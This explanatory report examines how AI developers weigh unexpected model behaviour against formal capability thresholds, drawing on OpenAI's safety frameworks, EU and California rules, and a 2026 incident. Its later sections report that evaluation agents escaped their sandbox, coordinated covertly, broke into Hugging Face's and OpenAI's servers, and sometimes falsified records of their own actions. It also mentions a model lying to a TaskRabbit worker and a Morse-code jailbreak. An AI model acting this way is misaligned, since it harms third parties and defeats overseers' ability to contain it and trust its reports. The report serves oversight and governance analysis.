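# Weighing unexpected AI behaviour against formal capability thresholds

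## Capability thresholds, evaluations and evidence from outside the tests

Companies that build the most capable AI models have promised to take extra precautions once a model becomes able to do certain dangerous things, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon. A capability threshold is the written description of such an ability, and a safety framework is the company policy that sets the thresholds and the safeguards each one requires. Developers judge whether a model has reached a threshold mainly through evaluations, which are planned, scored tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Sometimes a model scores below a threshold but then does something outside the scored tests that seems to exceed it. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from a Washington think tank, opens with an event that raised this problem in public. In July 2026, OpenAI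 disclosed that models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. A developer in this position has to decide how much weight to give the score and the event.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, surveyed the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of them set capability thresholds and eight state conditions for halting development, but only seven say the company intends to test in a way that does not underestimate the model's capabilities.

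### From threat model to safeguard

A threshold is based on a threat model, which is a plausible account of how an AI model could lead to severe harm. An invented example shows how a developer gets from a threat model to a decision.

Suppose a developer worries that a criminal with no technical training could use its model to shut down a town's water supply. In its threat model, the criminal breaks into the waterworks' office network, moves on to the machines that run the pumps, and stops them. Security experts tell the developer that untrained criminals nearly always fail at the break-in, so that step is the bottleneck, the obstacle that currently prevents the harm. The developer therefore defines its capability threshold as "the model enables an untrained person to break into the network of a small utility." It cannot test the model on a real waterworks, so it builds a proxy test of 40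 break-in exercises on a simulated network. It decides in advance that solving 20 exercises will indicate that the model may have reached the threshold (OpenAI calls such a score an indicative threshold). If the model solves that many, the developer must set up identity checks for users and monitoring of their requests before release. The model solves 12, and the developer releases it with its ordinary safeguards.

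The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an industry association's account of current practice, calls a test like this a bottleneck assessment. A method that takes fewer resources compares the new model's scores with those of an older model that the developer already considers safe. One that takes more resources simulates a large part of the attack from end to end.

Any step in this process can go wrong. The threat model may leave out an important route to harm. The developer has no threshold, for example, for a model that could attack the waterworks by itself, with no criminal involved. The experts may also have picked the wrong bottleneck. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a model that fails a test of devising new biological threats but still helps a weapons maker in ways nobody tested. Finally, the exercises may not represent the real task well,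 as two biology results reported by CSIS illustrate. In one study, non-experts using a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect of AI on completing the multistage work. A developer that had tested only protocol writing would have reached a much more alarming conclusion than one that had tested laboratory work.

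Setting the pass mark at 20 exercises rather than 10 also needs a justification. The Frontier Model Forum ranks moving from a score to a judgement about real danger among the hardest parts of evaluation. Developers make that judgement using comparisons to human experts, expert opinion and safety margins.

These failures can make a score too low or too high. The waterworks model's score of 12 is too low if the model refused some exercises or lacked a tool that a criminal would have. But *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also describes tests that overstate a model's ability, because the model saw the questions during training or because a multiple-choice format let it reach the answer by a shortcut. Trials with human participants can also overstate the danger, since the organisers give people a clear goal, a laboratory and materials that a real attacker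 would have to find. So an assessor who knows only that a test is flawed cannot tell whether the model is more or less dangerous than its score suggests.

### Capability, propensity and elicitation

Bengio and colleagues define a capability as a task or function that a system can perform "in specific conditions", and how competently it can do so. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a stricter, philosophical definition, under which a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". By this definition, a lucky success isn't enough, but a model can have a capability even if something, such as training to refuse, keeps it from trying.

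Assessors infer a capability of that kind from particular performances rather than observing it directly. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) argues that most evaluations skip this inference and treat the score as a measurement of capability, without specifying what "capability" means for that test.

The inference is harder because assessors rarely test a model on its own. They usually test it inside a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this software the harness and defines an AI agent of this type as the model plus the harness. A model that fails a test in one scaffold may pass it in another.

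Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability, through prompts, tools, more computation, fine-tuning (further training on selected data) or the removal of refusals. The reason to do it carefully, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, is to avoid underestimating what models can do. The difference between what a model did in a test and what it can do under better conditions is called the elicitation gap, and it can be large. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, cites work by METR on certain agentic tasks in which changes in elicitation made much more difference than changes of model version. The audit calls a claim about a model's ability "really just a claim about a testing configuration" if it omits the elicitation.

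Propensity is how readily a model does something it is able to do. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, distinguish it from capability using the example of shutdown. One model might try to prevent its own shutdown without knowing which commands would work, while another might manage it when a researcher asks but never attempt it otherwise. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) objects that many propensity tests confuse the two when the situations vary in difficulty, so a model may look well behaved when it was only incompetent. Thresholds mostly describe capabilities, which is why some developers keep versions of a model with reduced refusals for testing, as the Frontier Model Forum notes.

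Incidental evidence is an ability shown outside the scored result of a planned test. It can come from training, from the company's own use of the model, from customers, or from a test that was scoring something else. Suppose the waterworks model fails exercise 31, and the logs show that it spent the time taking control of the computer that runs the exercises. The takeover is incidental evidence, even though it happened during a test. The developer had set no pass mark for it, had never given older models the same opportunity, and doesn't know how often the model would do it again. The developer may still learn more about break-ins from this event than from the other 39 exercises put together. The Hugging Face break-in is also incidental evidence, since the evaluation was scoring the models on set problems.

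### Why a success and a failure differ in weight

If the waterworks model solves an exercise, and nobody leaked it the answer or helped it, then it can solve that exercise under those conditions. A failure has more possible explanations. METR's (2024) guidance on elicitation tells testers to separate "spurious" failures, which could easily be fixed, from "real" ones, which have no obvious fix. A failure caused by a broken tool is spurious, and testers who don't separate the two kinds will record it as a limit of the model.

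*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) concludes that a developer's capability evaluation is a lower bound. It measures what one team could elicit with its prompts, scaffold and budget, and an outsider with a better scaffold or more computing power may elicit more. According to *The Elicitation Game*, a study that hid abilities behind passwords to compare ways of recovering them, people have repeatedly found unsuspected abilities in models, sometimes long after release. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, which researchers discovered only after the system was public. The same paper concludes more generally that tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

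A test can miss an ability simply because the model rarely shows it. If a model succeeds at something once in 200 attempts, a test of 40 attempts will record no successes about four times in five. Customers who together make a million attempts will see it succeed thousands of times.

The asymmetry between successes and failures has two limits. First, a single success shows that something is possible, but a threshold may require more than that. Whether one success in 200 is enough depends on the threat. An attacker who can keep trying freely needs only one success, while an attacker with a single chance needs reliability. Second, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the limits of evaluations create uncertainty and "do not prove that a dangerous hidden capability exists". If they did, every model would count as having crossed every threshold, because no test can rule out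 every hidden capability.

### What planned tests do well, and what incidents add

Summerfield and colleagues at the AI Security Institute describe a good historical precedent for trusting planned tests over striking events. In the 1960s and 1970s, several research teams believed they had taught apes to use language. The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and the anecdote spread worldwide. The researchers recorded the most impressive combinations without asking how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace, who at first shared their belief, documented every interaction between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. He found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without noticing, and his negative results helped end the field's funding.

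Summerfield and colleagues see the same habits in research on whether AI models scheme against their developers. Their best example comes from tests of GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model. The model supposedly tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and falsely told the worker that it was blind. Retellings often omit that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing, which the model could not do.

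A planned test guards against this. The testers know the conditions, including who helped and with what, and they can run the test again. They can also give it to last year's model, or to people with no AI, to learn whether the ability is new. Preregistration, which means fixing the questions and scoring beforehand, prevents them from keeping only the runs that suit them. The Frontier Model Forum recommends preregistration only with reservations, because evaluators in such a young field often discover flaws in an experiment halfway through.

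Summerfield and colleagues' criticism applies most strongly to claims about propensity, because a single episode cannot show how often a model misbehaves. One well-documented case can, however, be strong evidence that a model is able to do something. Even then, as the TaskRabbit story illustrates, someone has to establish which parts of the work the model did.

Incidents can provide evidence that tests miss. A real network has real defences, whereas a safe test has to leave out much of what makes an attack hard or harmful. Ordinary use also includes tasks that no tester thought of. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which models fine-tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories, yet scored about as well as more reliable models on standard benchmarks. They also report that models increasingly recognise when they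 are being tested and behave differently. This makes any test score weaker evidence than behaviour in settings that a model has no reason to take for a test.

An incident usually cannot be used to estimate how often a behaviour occurs, because nobody knows how many times models had the same opportunity and did not take it, or how many similar events went unnoticed. It also tends to lack a comparison, so an assessor cannot say whether an older model would have done the same in the same situation.

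### The assessor's questions

An assessor with a low score and an awkward event to reconcile can take the questions in this order:

1. Do the developer's framework and the law allow the event to count as evidence, or do they tie the decision to test scores?
2. What did the model achieve, and does that satisfy each part of the threshold's wording?
3. Did the planned tests miss the ability, and if so, which link in the chain broke?
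4. How far should one observation move the estimate, given what the assessor believed beforehand?
5. How much of the result belongs to people who helped, and how much of the story depends on records that nobody outside the company can see?
6. Do usage data, staff surveys and field trials point the same way?
7. Which safeguards should the developer put in place while the answer is still uncertain, and which new tests could settle it?

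## What safety frameworks and laws let count as evidence

Whether an unexpected event can change a finding depends first on the developer's own rules. An assessor needs to know which models the framework covers, who makes the decisions, what evidence they must consider, and what would require them to reconsider a finding. OpenAI's framework allows its decision-makers to consider almost any evidence, including an incident, but rarely requires them to.

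### How OpenAI gets from tests to a finding

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is version 2 of a policy the company first published in December 2023. It sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). A model at High needs safeguards before deployment, and a model at Critical also needs them during development.

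Every model that the framework covers goes through automated tests before deployment. OpenAI calls these tests scalable evaluations, and each has its own indicative threshold. OpenAI can check the results with "deep dives", such as attacks by human experts, laboratory studies and tests by outside evaluators. Deep dives also include "any other activity" that the company's Safety Advisory Group requests, so the group could ask engineers to reconstruct an incident, or to repeat it under controlled conditions, and count that work as a deep dive.

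The testers try to match what a capable attacker could get out of the model by using its most powerful settings, the best available scaffolds and a version that almost never refuses. Even so, OpenAI regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what the model may do in the real world. The company promises to take this uncertainty into account but does not specify a margin, so two assessors could accept the principle and still disagree about whether a score just under the threshold is reassuring.

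Staff then compile the results in a Capabilities Report, along with "any noteworthy observations that should affect interpretation of the results". The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across OpenAI. The group uses the test scores and "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence" to reach its finding.

Suppose the developer in the waterworks example followed this procedure. Its model scored below the indicative threshold but took over the test computer during exercise 31. Staff could include the takeover in the Capabilities Report because it helps explain why the model failed that exercise. The advisory group could then decide that the takeover outweighs the score, since "totality of available evidence" is broad enough to include it.

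But they could also ignore it. The only example OpenAI gives of such evidence is information about how sound the tests were. A member of staff who saw the takeover as a fault in the test software might fix it, discard exercise 31 and leave the event out of the report. The framework does not require staff to report abilities that a test was not scoring.

### What a low score allows

After reading the Capabilities Report, OpenAI's advisory group can find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a deep dive. If the automated scores stayed below their indicative thresholds, the group can conclude that the model has neither High nor Critical capability and "recommend no further action".

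This clause is hard to reconcile with the lower-bound principle, under which a low score alone can't establish that the model is below the threshold. In the framework's defence, the clause says the group "may" stop at low scores, and the group must still judge by all the available evidence. But the group doesn't have to explain why a known incident didn't lead to a deep dive. OpenAI also says it wants tests that scale because it now releases models more often, and a group with many releases to review has an obvious reason to stop when the scores are low.

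The wording is narrower still for the Critical level, where OpenAI mentions the group's discretion to order deep dives for models "whose scalable evaluations indicate" that they may have Critical capability or be close to it. The group could still investigate a model with low scores, but it would have to use its general power to order deep dives, which has no such condition.

OpenAI's clause about safeguards gives a critic more support. If a model "appears likely to cross a capability threshold", OpenAI promises to start work on the safeguards before any formal finding. The clause doesn't require this judgement to be based on a test. The waterworks developer could therefore start preparing identity checks and monitoring because of the takeover alone, while the advisory group was still debating what it meant.

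### Why incidents count more easily against safeguards

The same framework is much more explicit about incidents when it covers whether safeguards work. Once a model crosses a threshold, OpenAI has to argue that its safeguards are good enough against both malicious users and a model that causes harm on its own initiative. An appendix of illustrative examples lists user reports, monitoring and manual inspection of past deployments as ways to check whether a model's values are sound. It also gives "trying to escape a container" (an isolated software environment) as evidence that a model does not reliably follow instructions.

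OpenAI explicitly counts an escape as evidence of a model's propensity, and uses that evidence to judge safeguards. It doesn't list escapes among the evidence about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

The rules for reopening a decision differ in the same way. If OpenAI finds "reasonable evidence" that its safeguards are not working as expected, it promises to check the information and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. It makes no matching promise for reasonable evidence that a capability finding was too low.

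This difference affects how a developer classifies an event. The waterworks developer could record the takeover as a containment failure, strengthen the test computer and leave its capability finding unchanged. That would be correct if, for instance, the computer had been so badly protected that any older model could have taken it over. But one event can show both that the containment was weak and that the model is good at breaking into computers. An outside critic should ask whether the developer considered the second possibility.

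OpenAI keeps a list of "Research Categories", abilities that it studies but does not yet treat as grounds for the High and Critical levels. One of them is the ability and propensity to undermine safeguards. If a model already has High or Critical capability in a main area, the argument for its safeguards must hold up against any ability of this kind that OpenAI has discovered. The framework doesn't restrict how OpenAI discovers it, so an incident counts as much as a test does. But this requirement doesn't apply to a model that OpenAI has placed below High, so rating a model too low would also keep this evidence from having any effect.

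### Whether the rules cover an internal research model

OpenAI applies the framework to a "deployment" with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards do not address. Its examples are:

- a frontier model that the company plans to release;
- an agentic system that substantially extends what AI can do, even if only staff use it;
- an existing model whose conditions of use change significantly, for example because users can now fine-tune it;
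- a minor update or a smaller copy of a model that turns out to be unexpectedly capable.

A research model built only for training and testing doesn't clearly fit any of these, because OpenAI might never release it and staff might never use it for their own work. For such models, the company promises to choose a point during development at which the framework will apply, if its "forecasts and threat models" justify it. The Safety Advisory Group decides doubtful cases.

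Relying on forecasts is a weakness when a model behaves unexpectedly, because developers have no reason to bring a model under the framework if they don't expect it to be dangerous. OpenAI requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, regardless of its plans for release. But someone must first find that the model is Critical, and the tests required for every covered model need only happen before deployment.

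The Hugging Face break-in illustrates a similar problem with monitoring. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI was not monitoring the unreleased model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, explained that it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company had focused its monitoring on the activities it considered riskiest, which were staff use of models and the largest runs of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It did not monitor every training run or test in which a model had tools.

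A low estimate of a model's ability can reduce the chance that anyone sees evidence against the estimate. OpenAI now requires monitoring when models at least as capable as Sol, which it had rated High, are trained by reinforcement learning with tools or evaluated with tools. The company estimates that this monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

### Who decides, and what reopens a finding

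The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but OpenAI's "Leadership", meaning the chief executive or a designee, makes the final decision. Leadership appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms and can decide without consulting the group. A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. Employees can report suspected violations of the framework, but nobody outside the company can demand a new assessment. OpenAI brings in outside evaluators when it thinks a model needs deeper testing and suitable evaluators are available.

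OpenAI gives several reasons for looking at a model again. New elicitation techniques can lead it to reassess its tests, and a change in how people can use a model can make the old Capabilities Report inapplicable. OpenAI also has a fast-track procedure for the rare case in which a risk of severe harm develops quickly, for example through "a change in our understanding of model safety". An incident could cause such a change, but the wording is that the company "can" request a fast track, so a quick review is optional.

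Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, set a firmer trigger. It required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure combining computing power with gains in efficiency) or after six months' worth of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer could also order an assessment at any time, including in response to an incident. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework used alert thresholds, which are test scores set to give warning before a model reaches a dangerous level. Anthropic issued version 3 in February 2026 and Google DeepMind updated its framework in April 2026, so these older clauses show how a trigger can be written but may no longer bind either company.

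Outsiders may also never learn that OpenAI considered an incident. For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, its reasoning, and any other information about the model's abilities that was "decisive in the decision to deploy". If the advisory group discussed the waterworks takeover and dismissed it, OpenAI could argue that the takeover had not been decisive and leave it out.

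### Whether version 2 still applies

In August 2026 OpenAI announced it would revise the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) calls this a rewrite of the company's main safety document. OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current framework, and that it planned to involve outside organisations.

OpenAI nevertheless kept using version 2's terms. It had written in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. On 1 September it announced in *Path to Astra* that a model called Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and linked to the April 2025 version. On 17 November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a report on a later model's abilities and safeguards, still used the same areas and High and Critical levels. An assessor should therefore start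 from version 2 and treat the August announcement as a plan.

OpenAI's newer documents suggest where a revision might close the gaps. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, proposes that developers document why training is safe before continuing any large reinforcement learning run. Its guidelines include a section on investigating misalignment incidents, in which a model acted against its developer's intentions. OpenAI wrote that it was still working on a framework to codify these practices. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* treated research as a separate stage, with its own safeguards alongside those for internal use and release. If the revised framework also separated capability findings by stage, it would settle whether a research model is covered.

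Incident reports also have to reach the people who make the findings. In *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in September that OpenAI was introducing a new process for staff to report safety problems internally. Such a process makes an event like the waterworks takeover less likely to be overlooked in a test log, though the advisory group could still give it no weight.

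### What the Frontier Governance Framework adds

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second policy to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the Preparedness Framework was still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, but the newer policy is much clearer about incidents than the framework is.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists the sources that the company's risk assessments draw on, including monitoring after release, experience with other deployed models and, "if applicable", investigations of serious incidents. Assessments may take place at any time, including during development. These provisions are the plainest statement in either policy that incidental evidence counts. The framework also covers smaller harms than the older Preparedness Framework, which is concerned with thousands of deaths or grave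 injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The newer policy includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

The policy also describes a precaution that OpenAI has applied to some models, treating them as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out, "even in the absence of direct evidence". It took this approach to Astra at first. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI based its doubt about Astra on test results and expert assessments, and noted that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in.

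OpenAI writes that some evaluations can help rule out a dangerous capability, even though passing them doesn't establish that the model has it. This seems to conflict with the lower-bound principle, which the same document repeats, but the reasoning works if the test is easier than the real task. A model that cannot break into a simplified network, even with good tools and plenty of attempts, probably cannot break into a real one, though a model that can might still fail on the real one. But this holds only if the model failed because the task was too hard. The waterworks model failed exercise 31 because it was taking over the computer instead, so that failure rules out very little.

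The policy applies to models that OpenAI has released, but to models used internally only "in some cases", where the risk is that a model gets around human oversight. A break-out by a research model might qualify on that ground, but the wording is unclear. Under OpenAI's separate incident response plan, investigators determine an incident's root cause, scope and impact, fix the causes, and work out whether the company must report the event. The plan's steps don't include checking whether the model is more capable than its last assessment showed.

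OpenAI provides for lighter evaluations when it has "reason to believe a model's risk profile may have materially changed". It also promises to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that justification. Those conditions would be very useful to a critic after an incident. If the waterworks developer had written "we accept the risk because the model cannot break into computers without help", the takeover would contradict its stated reason for releasing the model.

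### What the law requires after an incident

The EU and California both require developers to report certain incidents, but only the EU's rules connect an incident to a new assessment of the model.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign its safety and security chapter must send the EU's AI Office a first report on a serious incident. The deadline is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

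Developers have a separate duty to update the Model Report, in which they explain to the AI Office why a model's risks are acceptable. OpenAI says it will complete a new risk assessment and update the report as appropriate if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this explanation has been "materially undermined". It gives a serious incident as one example of such grounds, and the Code also includes near misses and incidents involving a similar model. A break-out by an unreleased research model might therefore oblige a developer to reassess a related model that it already sells in Europe.

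The developer still has to judge whether the event undermined its explanation. If it considers the incident irrelevant to its reasons for accepting the risk, it can report the incident without changing its assessment. OpenAI also reviews every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, but it will skip the update if a model's capabilities have not materially changed. When an incident reveals an ability the model already had, only the developer's knowledge has changed. The six-month rule, read literally, would then let the developer do nothing, so a critic should rely on the duty to reassess when the explanation no longer holds.

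California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert an authority such as the police within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the incidents the law defines involve actual harm, such as a death or injury caused by a loss of control over a model. No harm is required if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but the deception doesn't count if it happened in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

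That last condition suits incidental evidence quite well, because a developer may have to report a model that deceives it during a test of something else. Deception during a test for deception is an ordinary test result, and the law lets the developer decide how to handle it. But a model that broke into another company's computers without deceiving its own developer or hurting anyone would probably fall outside the definition, even if it had shown great skill.

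California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. The law doesn't order a new capability assessment after an incident, but it can make a developer's own promise to reassess a model legally binding. OpenAI has named the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under this law, so its promises carry legal weight. Many of them are hard to enforce because OpenAI qualified them with phrases such as "may", "if applicable" and "as appropriate".

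The table compares the two OpenAI policies with the two sets of legal rules.

| Rules | Who decides whether a model has crossed a threshold or its risk is acceptable | Do incidents count as evidence? | What leads to a new assessment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 | OpenAI's leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse decisions | For safeguards, yes, by example; for capability, only under "totality of available evidence" | New elicitation methods, changed conditions of use or an unexpected jump in ability; an incident may lead to one |
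| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | OpenAI, with recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group | Yes, by name, "if applicable" | Reason to believe that the risk has materially changed; for models under EU law, also an undermined justification |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer, which reports to the AI Office | Yes, including near misses | Reasonable grounds to believe that the justification for accepting the risk no longer holds |
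| California's SB 53 | The developer, under its own published framework | The law requires reports of narrowly defined incidents | Nothing in the law itself; the developer must keep any promise in its framework |

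## Establishing what the model did and comparing it with the threshold

OpenAI's framework defines Critical cybersecurity capability by what a model can do, so an assessor has to start with what the models did in July 2026. Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. One is a technical report by OpenAI, which ran the models and holds the logs. The other is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

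### The break-in

The models were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity evaluation. Each AI agent received a piece of software with a specified flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string of text called a flag. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, in a sandbox (an isolated virtual computer) without internet access. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another were among those 198.

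Agents had already got around these restrictions during training. In May they began leaving messages for one another on an internal service that OpenAI provided for installing software, and on 26 May some of them reached the internet. By the end of June, agents had administrator access to the service. They overloaded it on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, closed the route it knew about and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. The break-in followed within days:

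- 8 July: Agents regained internet access and set up a new message board.
- 10 July: An agent found 14 working credentials of Hugging Face users, already exposed online, and shared them on the board.
- 11 July: Agents obtained secret credentials from Hugging Face's production systems, which run its live service. Later that day they ran their own commands there.
- 12 July: Agents had administrator-level access to several groups of servers, less than 13 hours after they first ran commands on one.
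- 13 July: Agents copied private source code before Hugging Face shut them out.

OpenAI found that agents ran commands on 41 of the production units that process datasets for Hugging Face. They took full control of at least one underlying machine, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained production credentials and a limited amount of internal data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported no sign of tampering with the models and datasets that the public uses. Hugging Face knew then that an AI system had carried out the attack, but did not yet know whose it was. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July and disclosed this the next day.

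Agents also attacked OpenAI. On 19 July some of them gained administrator control of a group of servers that OpenAI used for research. OpenAI treats this as separate from the Hugging Face intrusion and attributes part of it to a different internal model, which is related to Astra but had different later training. An assessor who merged the two incidents would attribute one model's actions to another.

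### Which model did what

OpenAI's newest released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and an internal research model that the company calls Internal Model 1 both took part in the Hugging Face intrusion. METR estimates that Internal Model 1 powered about 95% of the agents in the attack and Sol about 5%. The two models were about the same size, but OpenAI had trained Internal Model 1 to be especially persistent and to work with other agents.

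The research model's agents found the exposed credentials and drove the main chain of compromises. Sol's part was much smaller. One Sol agent repeated an attack that another agent had already worked out and got into a different Hugging Face server, but failed to go further. Another read ten protected rows of a dataset using a credential from the message board. A third copied a small amount of private data into a public dataset.

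OpenAI's first disclosure (2026) makes this division easy to miss because it attributes the incident to "a combination" of the company's models and names Sol first. The incident shows that Sol could follow a path that others had opened, so the case for a Critical rating has to rest on the research model.

Both models ran without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its products. No classifiers blocked dangerous requests, no second model reviewed risky actions, and OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse. These conditions don't count against a capability finding, because the framework calls for testing models with almost no refusals, but they do matter for propensity. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, in a test built after the incident, the ordinary ChatGPT scaffold and instructions could cut the rate at which a model attacked infrastructure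 more than a hundredfold. A model that attacks less often may still be just as capable when it does attack.

### Attempts, help, luck and defences

Besides which model acted, an assessor needs to know what tools and permissions it had, how many attempts it made, who helped it, how lucky it was and how well the target was defended. Each of these can make the same result more or less impressive.

Each agent had a working computer and could install software through OpenAI's internal service. OpenAI had not given the agents permission to use the internet or contact other agents. Some could run for days and reason at far greater length than OpenAI's products allow, but the framework prescribes this for tests.

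The number of attempts is harder to establish. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents. About 1,200 of them used the main message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI withheld the exact number of agents and their computing budgets as trade secrets. It also mentions failed attacks without saying how many there were. So nobody outside the company can work out the success rate or how much it would cost to repeat the intrusion.

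Hugging Face could not have told from its own logs how many agents were involved. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and attributed them to an autonomous agent system. Only the developer's transcripts showed that hundreds of separate agents were responsible.

#### Help from people and from other agents

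Neither investigation found a person directing the attack. The agents had instructions to use only the flaw specified in their task. OpenAI's staff missed chances to stop them. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that the run could continue, which gave the agents more time but no new skills.

The agents helped one another a great deal by sharing credentials, working attacks and files, and by assigning each other tasks. METR concluded that the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, although METR's clearest examples come from attempts to trick the evaluation's scoring, not from Hugging Face. OpenAI also wrote that pooling their work made the agents much more capable than any one of them was individually.

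The break-in therefore doesn't show that a single copy of the research model could have got into Hugging Face. Whether this matters depends on what OpenAI means by "model" in its threshold. Testers are supposed to use the best available scaffold, and an attacker with enough computing power can run a thousand copies, so the message board counts as part of a scaffold even though the agents built it themselves. It would be strange to rate a model as safer because it is dangerous only when many copies are running, since many copies are easy to run.

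It is unclear how many copies the attack needed. Some agents duplicated or obstructed each other's work, and individual agents made several of the main breakthroughs. For example, the agent that found the Hugging Face credentials was also the first to extract secrets from the company's production systems. Twenty agents might have achieved the same result or made no progress.

#### How much was luck

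Other people's security lapses had made some systems easier to access. Several Hugging Face users and a user of another service had exposed their credentials online. A customer of Modal, a cloud computing provider, was running an application that did not require a login, and agents took it over and used it as a base.

Human attackers also depend on mistakes such as exposed credentials, and looking for them is part of the skill. With hundreds of agents searching, it was also more likely that one of them would find something. The Hugging Face credentials belonged to ordinary users, so they gave the agents roughly the access they had tried to get, apparently without success, by opening their own accounts. This made the start easier, but getting from a user's account into the company's servers took zero-days (software flaws unknown to those who could fix them).

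#### How well defended the target was

The security team at Hugging Face, a real company, detected and stopped the intrusion, but agents spent about two days inside the company's systems and spread quickly once they had a foothold. OpenAI concluded that autonomous agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments".

OpenAI had mixed incentives in describing the target as hardened. A hardened target makes OpenAI's failure to contain the model look more excusable, but it also brings the model closer to the Critical threshold. Because of the second effect, the description is some evidence that the target was hardened, though it is still one company's description of another company's defences. METR did not examine the point.

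METR's investigation confirms some parts of the story much better than others. METR and OpenAI agreed that it would not cover the extent of the security compromise, and METR relied on the two companies for some technical details. Its own evidence is about how the agents reasoned, how they cooperated and how many there were. METR had about 1,300 transcripts and estimates that it saw a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board in the week it studied. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified some records of their own actions, apparently as small experiments.

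There was so much material that METR had to use GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read much of it, and METR warns that Sol may have overstated how well the agents coordinated. METR also could not question the research model, because OpenAI had deactivated it. An assessor can therefore be fairly confident that no person directed the attack and that many agents took part, but has to rely on what the companies say about how difficult it was.

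### The event against the Critical threshold

Under OpenAI's framework, a model can reach Critical in cybersecurity in either of two ways. They have no names in the framework, but naming them helps to tell them apart.

A model meets the zero-day condition if it can, with no help from people, find zero-days in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and turn them into working exploits "of all severity levels". An exploit is a way of using a flaw to make software do something its owner doesn't want.

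The strategy condition covers a model that plans and carries out "end-to-end novel strategies" for attacking "hardened targets" when given "only a high level desired goal".

| Condition | Element | What the public record supports | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-day | "all severity levels" | Undecidable | OpenAI does not define the levels |
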